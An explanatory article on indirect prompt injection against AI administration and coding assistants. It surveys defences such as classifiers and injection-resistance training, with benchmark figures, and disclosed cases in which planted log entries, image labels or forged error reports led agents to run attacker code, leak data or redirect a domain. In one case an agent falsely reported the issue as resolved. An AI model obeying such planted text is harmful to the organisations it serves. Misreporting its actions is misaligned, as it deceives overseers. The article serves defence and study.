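# Prompt injection against AI assistants in administration tools, and how a classifier layer can catch it

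## What is an AI administration assistant, and what is prompt injection?

An AI administration assistant is a language model built into the tools people use to run computer systems, such as a cloud provider's web console, a monitoring system, a container platform or a command line. It reads the records those systems keep about themselves, and in many products it can also run commands on them. In a prompt injection attack, someone places text where a language model will read it, so that the text, rather than the people in charge of the model, determines what the model does next. Administration assistants are exposed because the records they read contain a lot of text written by strangers. One defence is a classifier, a separate program that examines what the assistant reads or is about to do and raises an alarm if it detects a likely attack.

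Such assistants are in everyday use. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one called Ops Agent (formerly DevOps Agent), which starts investigating as soon as an alert or support ticket arrives. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reported in December that such agents help smaller teams find root causes and patch faster.

### Three ordinary tasks

The simplest thing an administrator can ask for is an explanation of a log entry. A log is a program's running record of events, and its entries are often cryptic. In Google's cloud console, the administrator selects an entry and clicks a button, and the logging service sends the entry's text to the assistant, Gemini Cloud Assist, with a prompt to summarise it. According to Google Cloud's *Summarize log entries with Gemini assistance*, the service sends nothing else, not even neighbouring entries or information about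 the project.

An assistant needs more material to find the cause of an outage. Google Cloud's *Troubleshoot issues with Gemini Cloud Assist investigations* describes an assistant that goes through logs, configurations and metrics, ranks what it finds, links each finding to the underlying data, and then suggests one or more probable causes and next steps. Most of this material is usually called telemetry, which means the logs, metrics, traces (records of a request's path through several services) and alerts that systems produce about themselves.

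Some assistants also apply the fix. Microsoft gives an example for its Azure SRE Agent (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping services running). At 3:47 a.m., an alert is raised about high memory use on a production service. The agent acknowledges the alert, finds memory use at 94% after a two-hour climb, checks that nobody has deployed new code, and retrieves a note that a restart fixed the same problem before. It proposes a restart. A person clicks "Approve", the agent restarts the service, and memory use falls to 42%.

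### The working loop

An assistant that investigates or repairs works in a loop. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets it out for OpenAI's command-line assistant Codex, and other products follow the same order:

1. The user makes a request. The surrounding application joins it to standing instructions and to a list of the tools available, and sends the whole to the model.
2. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request to run a command, read a file or query a service.
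3. The application carries out the call and collects the tool output, the text that comes back.
4. The application appends this output to the context, meaning all the text that the model has before it when it decides its next step.
5. The application queries the model again with the longer context. The model either makes another tool call, which leads back to step 3, or writes its answer to the user.

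Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model only emits a structured request, which other software executes, so something can always intervene before the request is carried out. The context also accumulates as the loop runs. Each new prompt in Codex contains the previous one in full, and Bolin notes that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls for a single user request. A log line returned by the second call is normally still in the model's context at the fiftieth, unless the application has condensed the conversation to save space.

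An assistant's tools can come from developers other than its maker. Many are connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents as an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside data and tools. The owner of a data source sets up an MCP server for it, and any assistant that supports the protocol can connect. Responsibility for safety is then shared between the assistant's maker and the people who run the servers. Codex confines its own shell tool to a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network, but Bolin points out that this sandbox does not cover tools from MCP servers, which have to enforce their own limits.

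### Whose credentials, and for what

Every command runs with the rights of some account, but which account depends on the product. A Google investigation uses the access of the user or service account that starts it, and Google Cloud states that it never uses this access to change data. The AWS agent works through roles that the customer sets up, and AWS restricts the agent's built-in tools so that they can open tickets and support cases but cannot change anything else. Azure's agent can do far more. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, the agent has its own account with either "Reader" rights, which allow only diagnosis, or "Privileged" rights, which also allow changes. If the account lacks a right, the agent can ask an administrator to let it use theirs for that one operation. With sufficient rights, it can run almost any Azure command, although Microsoft blocks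 deletions and all commands that touch the vault where customers keep passwords and keys.

These differences depend on whether a tool is read-only and just returns information, or changes something, for example by restarting a service, resizing a machine or granting somebody a role. Azure's agent runs read commands immediately. For commands that change infrastructure, Microsoft offers a Review mode, in which an administrator must approve each one, and an Autonomous mode, in which the agent acts and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents, yet it lists Autonomous as the default for incident response plans. The approval buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so the agent sends e-mails and chat messages and queries outside data sources without approval.

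The "read-only" label on an MCP tool may be wrong. A server can mark its tools as read-only or destructive, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) project calls these marks hints and tells client applications to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. Nothing in the protocol stops a server from marking a tool as read-only and deleting files with it. The tool's permissions do limit what it can do, which is why AWS advises customers to grant its agent only read-only permissions.

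Even a truly read-only tool carries a different risk. Its output goes into the model's context, which is how an outsider's text reaches the model.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. It refers to an attack that exploits the way an application combines its developer's instructions with text from elsewhere and sends both to a model as one prompt.

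In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types something that makes the application drop its assigned task or reveal its developer's instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the instructions in content that the assistant reads while doing its user's task. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, they observed, people had assumed that the attacker was the person prompting the model. They showed that an outsider with no access to the application could steer it by planting text in data it was likely to retrieve, and demonstrated this on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and their own test applications. They also warned that models built into system infrastructure could become back doors to rights an attacker does not hold, which fairly describes the worry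 about administration assistants three years later.

Direct injection matters less here, because an administrator who tricks an assistant into restarting a server could usually have restarted it anyway, unless the assistant's account has rights that the administrator lacks. With indirect injection, the person who wrote the text may have far fewer rights than the account that acts on it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this to the "confused deputy", a long-known security flaw in which a less-privileged attacker gets a privileged component to make a request for them. The post calls language models inherently confusable because they enforce no boundary between instructions and data within a prompt.

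Jailbreaking is often confused with prompt injection. Willison (2024), the programmer who named prompt injection, wrote a post distinguishing the two. In his definitions, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, jailbreaking tries to subvert the safety filters built into a model, while prompt injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text. Greshake and colleagues also count users' attempts to get round content restrictions as prompt injection. Willison's distinction is more useful for administration assistants. A jailbreak seeks output that the model's maker has prohibited, whereas an injected instruction may ask for something administrators routinely request, such as restarting a server or loosening a firewall rule. Even perfect safety filters would give the model no reason to refuse such a request, which is wrong only because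 the administrator didn't make it.

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) defines an injection as a passage in a tool output that directs the agent towards something the user never asked for. (A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations instead of the text.) By this definition, a message reminding a colleague to bring a laptop to a workshop is not an injection, though it is phrased as an instruction. Logs contain many similar cases, since package managers and compilers routinely print a suggested command to run next.

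The definition fits less well when the planted text contains no instructions. Schneier (2025), in *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data*, reports on research in which false telemetry gave a plausible but wrong explanation of an error. ("AIOps" is the industry term for using AI in IT operations.) The assistant then drew a harmful conclusion by itself, for example that it should replace a software package with an older, vulnerable version. The attacker still decides what happens to the system, so a defence that looks only for commands addressed to the model would miss this attack.

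### What the attacker controls

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker can and cannot do. Here the attacker can only control some of the text that the systems record. The attacker cannot alter the model or its standing instructions, and cannot switch off or retrain the classifier. The administrator is honest and makes a genuine request.

An attacker needs no special access to get text into a system's logs. A web server usually logs the requests it rejects as well as the ones it serves. The researchers whose work Schneier describes planted their telemetry by sending requests that caused errors, with no prior knowledge of the target system. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats telemetry as "an observation channel that an adversary can write to". AWS adds a second kind of attacker, the authorised user who can edit a log or a resource tag (a label on a server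 or a disk). Such a user may have permission to label a disk but not to change the server it belongs to, while the assistant that reads the label may well have permission to change that server.

A standardised telemetry record can still contain an outsider's text, because it may have a field for the error message or the requested address, and that field holds what the sender put there unless the pipeline strips it. One commenter on Schneier's post doubted that outsiders can write whatever they like into production telemetry, since pipelines normally standardise it before anyone uses it. That objection is reasonable as far as format goes. AWS makes its customers responsible for ensuring that connected data sources contain trusted data. This is hard to do for a log of requests from the public internet, because the log is meant to record what strangers send.

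An attacker may know about the classifier without controlling it. An adaptive attacker adjusts the attack to the defence in place. Kale and Vishwanath exclude adaptive attackers from their study, so their measurements are weaker evidence of how a defence would fare against a determined opponent.

### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier sorts inputs into classes, in this case harmless and suspicious. It typically learns from labelled examples of both, and for each new input it computes a score, often between 0 and 1. The threshold is the score above which it flags the input. Suppose that a classifier screens 10,000 tool outputs, 100 of which contain an injection, with these invented results:

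| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool outputs with an injection | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless tool outputs | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |

The detection rate is the share of injections that the classifier flags, 90 out of 100, or 90%. The miss rate is the remaining 10%, which the classifier lets through. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags, 99 out of 9,900, or 1%.

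Even with a false-positive rate of 1%, more than half of the 189 alarms in the table are false. The proportion gets much worse as attacks get rarer. With the same classifier and 100 injections among a million tool outputs, there would be 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 112 would be real. False alarms also become more likely as an assistant's run gets longer. If each harmless output has an independent 1% chance of setting off an alarm, a run of 100 tool calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99^100). This is why Kale and Vishwanath hold that a detector is usable only with a very low false-positive rate. It is also why many deployed systems run a fast filter on everything and a slower check, taking perhaps a second per item, only on what the filter flags.

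Raising the threshold reduces false alarms and increases misses, and lowering it does the reverse. An operator can leave it at a default such as 0.5. Kale and Vishwanath also test running the classifier on an application's normal traffic and setting the threshold so that it flags 1% of that traffic. This fixes the false-positive rate in advance and requires no examples of attacks, but it doesn't guarantee any particular detection rate.

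A classifier can run at two points in the working loop. An input screen examines tool output before or as the model reads it, between steps 3 and 4. An action check examines a proposed tool call before it runs, between steps 2 and 3. Commercial products can accommodate both. AWS's listed safeguards include classifiers that detect injections before they can affect the agent's behaviour, and Microsoft lets customers attach safety checks that run before or after particular tool calls.

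An input screen has to recognise an attack from the text alone, among thousands of harmless entries, whereas an action check can compare a specific command with what the administrator asked for. But an action check works only when the assistant tries to act. If an administrator only wants a log entry explained, the assistant makes no further tool call, so there is no action to check. A planted entry can still cause harm by leading the assistant to give a false account of the fault, which can persuade the administrator to run the harmful command themselves.

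## How does text in a log or file come to steer the assistant?

Suppose that an online shop runs a web server, and that an administration assistant can read the server's logs and run commands on it. An outsider requests a page that does not exist, and in place of the page's name puts a sentence recommending a restart of the web service. A restart does little harm, since the shop merely goes offline for a few seconds. The sentence reaches the assistant like this:

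1. The server cannot find the page. It returns an error to the outsider and writes an entry to its error log, with the time, the sender's network address and the requested address. The outsider's sentence is part of the requested address, so it is now in the log.
2. Later that day, an administrator notices a rise in errors and asks the assistant to find out why.
3. The model replies with a tool call to read the latest few hundred lines of the error log.
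4. The application carries out the call and appends the lines to the context, which now holds the developer's standing instructions, the administrator's question and the outsider's sentence.
5. The application queries the model again, and the model chooses its next step. It may ask to see the server's configuration, or it may ask to restart the service.

The outsider never logs in and has permission only to request web pages. If the service restarts, it is because the assistant's permissions allow it. Yet every program has worked correctly, since a web server should log failed requests and an assistant that has to explain errors should read the error log. The outcome depends on how the model chooses in step 5.

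### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads its context as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The application divides this sequence with role markers, special tokens that show where the developer's instructions, the user's message or a tool's output begins and ends. The model uses the whole sequence to compute a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, appends it and repeats the process to write a tool call. Every token in the context can affect these probabilities, whoever wrote it.

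Other systems separate instructions from data more strictly. A program can send a database its query and a customer's input separately, so the database never interprets the input as part of the query. Processors can mark a region of memory as data and block execution of anything stored there. A language model has no equivalent. Role markers are tokens in the same sequence as the log lines, and they affect the output only because the model learned in training how to treat the text that follows them. Removing the log's influence entirely would not help either, because the administrator wants an answer that depends on the log.

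*RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker et al., 2026), a paper on training models to resist injections, measured this influence inside Gemma-4-12B, a small open model. It compared the model's internal state, layer by layer, in 88 pairs of contexts that were identical except for an injection in a tool output. The effect peaked about two-thirds of the way through the model's 48 layers, where the injection changed the state by 45% of its size. The paper also checked what the model did next in 72 of the pairs, and in 62.5% of these the model began the planted tool call.

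Models learn to treat tool output with more caution than a user's request. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) attributes this partly to deliberate training and partly to ordinary training data, which is largely recorded conversations where models nearly always obey the developer's instructions. A model that learns this pattern will trust text in the developer's and user's roles more than text from tools, even when no surrounding software enforces the difference.

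An attacker can also exploit the learned ranking. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) examines injections that cause role confusion, an error in which a model treats an instruction as if it came from a more privileged source. Impersonating the developer gains an attacker more when the model obeys its developer more reliably.

### What makes administration data difficult

An assistant that reads e-mail is open to the same mechanism, but administration data has three features that make the problem worse.

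Systems record hostile input on purpose, because someone investigating an attack on a server wants the attacker's exact requests as evidence. A filter that deleted suspicious text from the stored log would destroy that evidence. The text also remains for as long as the log is kept, so an assistant can read a request from March in May, when an administrator is asking about something else.

Genuine administration data is also full of instructions. A database's error message may name the setting to change. A runbook, the written procedure for dealing with a known fault, is mostly commands, and a company connects its runbooks to the assistant so that the assistant will follow them. A model that ignored every instruction in a tool output would be safe from planted commands but not very useful. Dhouib and colleagues found that training against injections can push a model in this direction. In one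 of their examples, a user told the model to change a password without further help. The model without injection training fetched the verification code through its tools and changed the password, while the model with that training stopped and asked the user for the code.

The assistant's rights also matter. In their threat model, Dhouib and colleagues assume that whenever an attack aims at a tool call, the model has the necessary tool, so no attack fails merely because the action is impossible. This would be pessimistic for an assistant that only books travel, but it is close to the truth for an administration assistant with a command line, since that one tool can restart services, edit files and change access rights.

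### Planted commands and planted evidence

The sentence in the shop's log was a planted command because it recommended an action. The outsider could aim for the same restart by planting false evidence instead, like the false telemetry in Schneier's account. For example, the planted text could resemble a report of the server running out of memory. When the administrator asks what is wrong, the model would find apparent evidence of a memory fault and might suggest a restart, which is a common remedy.

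Teaching a model to rank instructions by their source protects against planted commands at best, because false evidence contains no order to disregard.

No training can teach a model to tell a forged log line from an identical one produced by a real memory fault if the line is all it sees. It will either fall for the forgery or overlook the real fault. To tell them apart, it needs other information, such as the server's own memory readings or the fact that the "report" sits in a field that holds whatever address the visitor typed. Microsoft's Azure agent checked memory use before it proposed its restart in the example given earlier. The same check in the shop would have taken one more tool call and shown nothing unusual. A planted explanation is most dangerous when the assistant, or a hurried administrator, skips that check.

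### Training models to rank instructions by source

Early language models learned to follow instructions without learning which ones to follow. Developers now train them on an instruction hierarchy, which *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* traces to work by Wallace and colleagues in 2024. The developer's instructions take precedence over the user's, and the user's over anything in a tool output. To teach this, developers build training examples in which two sources conflict, such as a user asking for a summary of a document that contains an order to do something else. They then adjust the model until it follows the higher-ranked source.

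This kind of training doesn't always work. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026), which describes it, reports that eight in ten models gave away secrets in their developers' instructions.

An instruction hierarchy also helps only when instructions conflict, and in administration there is often no obvious conflict. The administrator wants a fault fixed, and the runbook gives the fix. A planted command presented as a fix looks much the same. The model therefore has to learn which instructions in a tool output belong to the task, which is harder than learning to give tool outputs the lowest priority.

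Dhouib and colleagues argue that existing training methods teach this badly. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers give the model good answers to imitate. In preference optimisation, they give it a good and a bad answer to the same context and train it to favour the good one. When the examples are about injections, both methods repeatedly push the model away from following directions in tool outputs, and do little to encourage it when the directions are legitimate. RAISED sets a different target: with an injection in its context, the model should do whatever it would have done without one. The training has four steps:

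1. A frozen copy of the model invents small practice environments, each with simulated data, working tools, a user's request and an automatic check of success. The researchers steer it towards tasks that it can complete only by following a legitimate direction in a tool output.
2. The frozen copy attempts each task. For the runs they keep, the researchers record the probabilities that it gave to possible next tokens at every point.
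3. In a separate role, the frozen copy writes injections and chooses where in the tool outputs to insert them. It does not see the user's request while doing so.
4. A second copy, the student, reads the same runs, sometimes clean and sometimes with the injections. Training adjusts the student until its probabilities match the recorded ones in both cases.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch: D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(v) log [q(v) / p(v)]. Here q(v) is the frozen copy's recorded probability for token v, p(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the possible tokens. The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they differ more.

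Suppose, with invented numbers, that the frozen copy has a 90% chance of checking the configuration next when it reads the shop's log without the outsider's sentence. The student reads the log with the sentence, and has a 40% chance of checking the configuration and a 55% chance of restarting the service. Training pushes the student's chance of checking the configuration back towards 90%, without teaching it that restarts are wrong or that it should ignore logs.

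Dhouib and colleagues compared RAISED with other defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, and on AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in shopping, daily life and the code-hosting site GitHub. AgentDyn bears more closely on administration, because its tool outputs may contain legitimate instructions that the model has to follow. These are the results for Gemma, in per cent:

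| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: tasks completed under attack | AgentDojo: attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 55.5 | 53.4 |
| Spotlighting (marks untrusted text for the model) | 80.4 | 55.8 | 43.9 | 61.7 | 55.4 | 54.6 |
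| PromptGuard 2 (input screen) | 84.5 | 42.9 | 16.1 | 60.0 | 34.1 | 37.9 |
| SecAlign++ (preference optimisation) | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 46.2 | 1.0 |
| RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 55.5 | 1.6 |

Both training methods stop nearly all of these attacks, but they differ in how much useful work the model can still do. On AgentDyn, SecAlign++ lowers ordinary task completion by 16 percentage points, and RAISED lowers it by less than two. The gap was wider in a controlled comparison on AgentDyn, where every method used the same training data. Supervised fine-tuning cut task completion from 61.7% to 17.5%, while RAISED's matching method left it at 55.5%. A model that has lost most of its ability to finish such tasks would be a poor choice for following runbooks, even if few attacks got through.

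Longer training can bring the same trade-off. Dhouib and colleagues doubled the length of SecAlign++ training on Nemotron, another open model. Attack success on AgentDojo fell from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a Python programming test fell from 64.6% to 13.4%, a loss that someone choosing a version by attack rate alone would have missed.

How much a defence helps depends on the model it protects. Only 5.8% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded against Qwen3.8-27B before any extra training, and RAISED reduced that to 0.9%. Spotlighting also achieved 0.9% on Qwen, but it made results slightly worse on Gemma.

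All of these attacks were static, meaning that the attackers did not adapt them to the model under test. Dhouib and colleagues also tried an automated adaptive attacker, but against most combinations of model and defence it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. They rightly do not count this as evidence of robustness, since the search may just have been poor. They have not tested RAISED on the largest models.

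RAISED's low attack rates are also little guide to how a model would handle false evidence planted about the fault it is investigating. Such evidence is designed to fit what the model is working on, whereas the frozen copy writes its injections without seeing the user's request and so cannot tailor them to the task.

### Injection rates for commercial models

OpenAI's models resist injection far better than an undefended Gemma, at least in OpenAI's own tests. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) says that OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection, which means about 2.9% of indirect attacks succeeded.

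The results for GPT-5.6 have the same pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate in August as about 0.05% against direct attacks, which OpenAI generated with a model trained to find them. Against indirect attacks, the rate was 3.77% for Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% for its sister models Terra and Luna. OpenAI's indirect category covers malicious instructions in any material that reaches the model through a tool, so it includes those an outsider writes into a log. Both sets of figures are for models that preceded GPT-6.2 Astra, the subject of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November.

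Anthropic has described Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect injection, a comparison with earlier Claude models and not with OpenAI's. Version 5.2 followed in November as Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Any resistance to injection the model acquired in training should therefore be the same in both, although results could differ in tests that leave the safeguards running.

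The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from PromptArmor, an outside company that sells security services. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark consists of long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks modelled on real ones. PromptArmor states that some of these attacks succeed against the Gemini 4 Carbon model, and that it knows of no other benchmark whose attacks do. If so, a model can resist every attack in the other benchmarks and still be vulnerable.

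Nobody can rank the three companies' models from results like these, because the results depend so much on the choice of test. Attacks on undefended Gemma succeeded 1.0% of the time in the basic setting of InjecAgent, a third benchmark that Dhouib and colleagues used, compared with 39.5% on AgentDojo and 53.4% on AgentDyn. OpenAI's percentages are averages over its own test environments, and TechRepublic cautions that they do not give the probability of a breach in real use.

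Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets and which safeguards are running. VentureBeat reported figures from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the rate would have passed 85% after ten attempts, so some of the tested situations must have been much harder to attack than others. The rate after many attempts is more relevant for a public web server, because an outsider can add another entry to the error log by sending another request.

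## Which administration assistants have been shown to follow planted text?

Researchers have used planted text to steer Google's Gemini Cloud Assist, Docker's assistant Ask Gordon, and the coding agents Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. A coding agent writes and runs software on a developer's machine. Once a company connects it to error reports or firewall logs, it does much of an administration assistant's work and is vulnerable to planted text in the same way. The harm ranged from a malicious link in a log summary to an agent redirecting a website's traffic and e-mail to a domain the attacker controlled.

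The firms behind these demonstrations, Tenable, Noma and Tenet Security, all sell security products. Google, Docker and Sentry acknowledged the findings about their own products, so there is little reason to doubt that those attacks worked. The security firms' claims about how many companies are at risk and which kind of defence works deserve more suspicion, because they bear directly on sales.

### Gemini Cloud Assist and log entries

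Gemini Cloud Assist explains log entries and answers questions about a customer's systems on Google's cloud. In December 2024, Tenable told Google that outsiders could write some of the log text that Gemini explained. When a browser requests a page, it sends a short description of itself, which the server may log. The sender can put any text in that description. According to Tenable's March 2025 advisory, *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, an attacker could use it to get instructions to Gemini.

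Tenable's *The Trifecta* names ten Google Cloud services that an attacker could have used in this way. The attacker only had to reach a service over the network, and needed neither an account nor permission to use it. An attacker could therefore have sent the same text to many companies at once without knowing anything about them.

Gemini could do less than the other assistants discussed here. It could write summaries, which at the time could include clickable links, and query Google services that list a customer's assets, monitor them and recommend changes.

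Tenable's researchers set up a mock victim with a small program running on Google's cloud. They sent the program a request containing planted text, then, acting as an administrator, asked Gemini to explain the resulting log entry. Gemini's summary included the attacker's message and a link to a phishing page, a fake page that collects passwords. The administrator would have seen the planted text itself only by expanding a section labelled "Additional prompt details". Tenable adds that nobody had to select the poisoned entry, because a general question, such as why an application was failing for some users, could also lead Gemini to read it.

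Tenable also describes a more serious attack, in which Gemini would look up a customer's publicly reachable assets or badly configured permissions and put the results in a link. Tenable says this "should be possible" given Gemini's permissions, but does not claim to have done it. The advisory's warning that attackers might take unauthorised actions is also hypothetical. Tenable shows that the phishing link attack could work but gives no success rate for it.

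Google already had some protections. Tenable noticed that links went through a Google address, that suspicious output came back cut short, and that Gemini sometimes refused to answer when it detected an injection. After the report, Google stopped making links in log summaries clickable, so an administrator now sees the address as plain text. Tenable dates Google's announcement of the fix to 5 March 2025, eleven weeks after the first report.

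### Ask Gordon and image metadata

Tenable also warned that an attacker could plant text in the descriptive data attached to cloud resources. Noma Labs, the research team of an AI security company, found a flaw of this kind in Docker. Developers use Docker to package a program with everything it needs into an image that others can download and run. Ask Gordon, the assistant built into Docker Desktop and Docker's command line, helps developers work with these images.

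Whoever builds an image writes its labels, which are short notes about such things as its version or maintainer. Intelligibberish's *DockerDash* points out that anyone can publish an image on Docker Hub, the public library that supplies the metadata Ask Gordon reads. The attacker depends on the victim more than in the Gemini case, because somebody has to come across the malicious image and ask the assistant about it, whereas a public web server logs a stranger's request automatically.

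Infosecurity Magazine's *DockerDash Exposes AI Supply Chain Weakness In Docker's Ask Gordon* reports that in cloud and command-line use, an attacker could get Ask Gordon to run code. In Docker Desktop, the assistant had read-only rights, but an attacker could still use it to steal data.

Noma's Sasi Levi, quoted by The Hacker News (2026), describes a three-stage attack that needs only one malicious label. Ask Gordon reads the label and interprets it as an instruction. It forwards the instruction to Docker's MCP Gateway, which connects the assistant to its tools, and the gateway carries it out. SecurityWeek's *DockerDash Flaw in Docker AI Assistant Leads to RCE, Data Theft* traces the flaw to the gateway, which executed what it received without validating it. An action check would sit at this point in the working loop.

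The Docker Desktop variant is more instructive for companies that rely on read-only permissions. Those permissions stop an assistant from deleting a container or changing a setting, but they don't stop it from leaking what it can read if it also has a way to send information out.

TechNadu's *DockerDash Ask Gordon AI Vulnerability Exposes Supply Chain Risks* lists two changes Docker made: requiring a person to approve the assistant's actions, and blocking the display of images from web addresses that a user supplies. The second change matters because fetching an image sends its address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain stolen data. Noma reported the flaw on 17 September 2025, and Docker released the fix in version 4.50.0 on 6 November. The flaw became public in February 2026.

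### Coding agents and Sentry error reports

Sentry collects error reports from other companies' software. If a shop's web page crashes in a customer's browser, the page sends Sentry a report so that the shop's developers can find the fault. Many developers now connect a coding agent to Sentry through MCP and ask the agent to fix any outstanding errors.

Anyone can write such a report. Visitors' browsers send the reports, so the web page has to contain the key that authorises them, and any visitor can read it. The key lets its holder submit reports but not read them. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) counts 2,388 organisations whose keys could be used to submit a forged report.

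Sentry's MCP server only provides data, but the coding agents could also run commands with all the permissions of the developer using them. On a typical developer's machine, those permissions include access to cloud account passwords and private code. The danger came from combining the two, so an administrator who reviewed only the Sentry connection would have found nothing alarming.

In an attack Tenet named "Agentjacking", its researchers wrote a fake error report formatted like Sentry's own advice on resolving an error, with a command as the supposed fix. When a developer asked the agent to deal with unresolved errors, the agent retrieved the report and ran the command, which downloaded a software package that Tenet had written for testing. According to HEAL Security's *New Agentjacking Attack Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent to Run Code*, the package checked whether credentials were present,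 recorded the sizes of certain configuration files, and sent Tenet a summary in messages marked as a security scan.

Tenet ran this test on other people's systems as well as its own. TechSpective (2026), which interviewed Tenet's chief executive, Barak Sternberg, reports that agents at more than 100 organisations acted on the forged error, including one at a company worth roughly $250 billion. This is stronger evidence than a demonstration on a mock victim, because these agents had the settings and safeguards their owners had chosen.

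The 85% success rate is harder to interpret. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* gives it for the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and The Hacker News (2026) connects it with tests against "over 100 organizations", but neither gives the number of attempts. If 100 is the number of organisations tested, about 85 attacks succeeded. If it is the number of successes, as Tenet's own wording suggests, there were nearly 120 attempts. Failures at real companies are also hard to count, because an agent that read the forged report and ignored it would have had no reason to contact Tenet, and neither would a company with no agent. The 85% may therefore come mainly from agents that Tenet operated.

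The figure of 2,388 organisations counts only keys that accept reports. A forged report does nothing unless the organisation also has an agent that reads Sentry's data and can run commands.

Tenet also tried instructing the agents to treat tool output as untrusted, and they ran the command anyway. According to TechSpective, Sternberg's explanation is that the agent finds the fix during its own investigation and so doesn't treat it as outside advice. Without a separate success rate for these runs, it is impossible to tell whether the instruction helped a little or not at all.

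Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June 2026 and published its findings six days later. Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to change how it accepts error reports. It added a filter that blocks one specific piece of text.

### Agents reading Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry records

In August, at the DEF CON security conference in Las Vegas, Tenet presented a group of attacks that it calls "GhostJacking". The agents were again coding agents, this time with the job of reviewing security events and errors on three widely used platforms. Cloudflare stands between websites and their visitors and blocks hostile requests, Datadog collects logs and other telemetry, and Sentry now has an AI agent of its own, called Seer, that analyses errors. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* gives the fullest account of the three demonstrations:

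| Platform | How an outsider's text got in | What the agent did | What Tenet found exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | The firewall blocked a request and logged its text | Changed the records that direct a domain's web traffic and e-mail | At least 48 organisations with a similar setup, six of them in the Fortune 500 |
| Datadog | An outsider submitted a log entry with a key found on a public website | Downloaded and ran the attacker's package | More than 2,700 keys |
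| Sentry | An outsider submitted an error report with a public key | Ran the attacker's package after Seer had endorsed the fix | Nearly 2,400 keys |

The Cloudflare attack did the most damage to the victim's systems. As intended, the firewall blocked the hostile request and recorded it word for word. When an analyst asked the agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treated the planted text as a security scan finding and "repaired" the victim's domain by pointing it at the attacker's. According to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*, the agent then reported the issue as resolved. An analyst who relied on that report would have had no reason to look further.

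The agent could do this only because it had permission to change Cloudflare's settings as well as read its logs. With read-only access, it could still have misled the analyst, but someone else would have had to make the change.

Tenet reports that the Cloudflare attack worked nine times out of ten against Claude Code, and SC Media identifies the underlying model as Claude Sonnet 4.6. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* adds that Tenet used the setup Cloudflare recommends. If the researchers made exactly ten attempts, the result is compatible with a true success rate between about 56% and almost 100%. Even the lower end would be alarming for an attack that takes one web request. The result may not hold for models newer than Sonnet 4.6.

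The accounts of the Datadog and Seer attacks describe successful runs but give no success rate. In the Datadog case, the planted entry was made to look like an urgent diagnostic alert, and Claude Code ran the attacker's command and exposed secrets and cloud credentials.

The Seer attack adds a second AI system to the chain. When Cursor queried Sentry, Seer read the forged error and included the attacker's remedy in its own analysis, which Cursor then acted on. Even if Sentry had labelled the error message as text from an unknown sender, Seer's summary could easily have omitted that label, and Cursor would have received the remedy as the conclusion of Sentry's own product.

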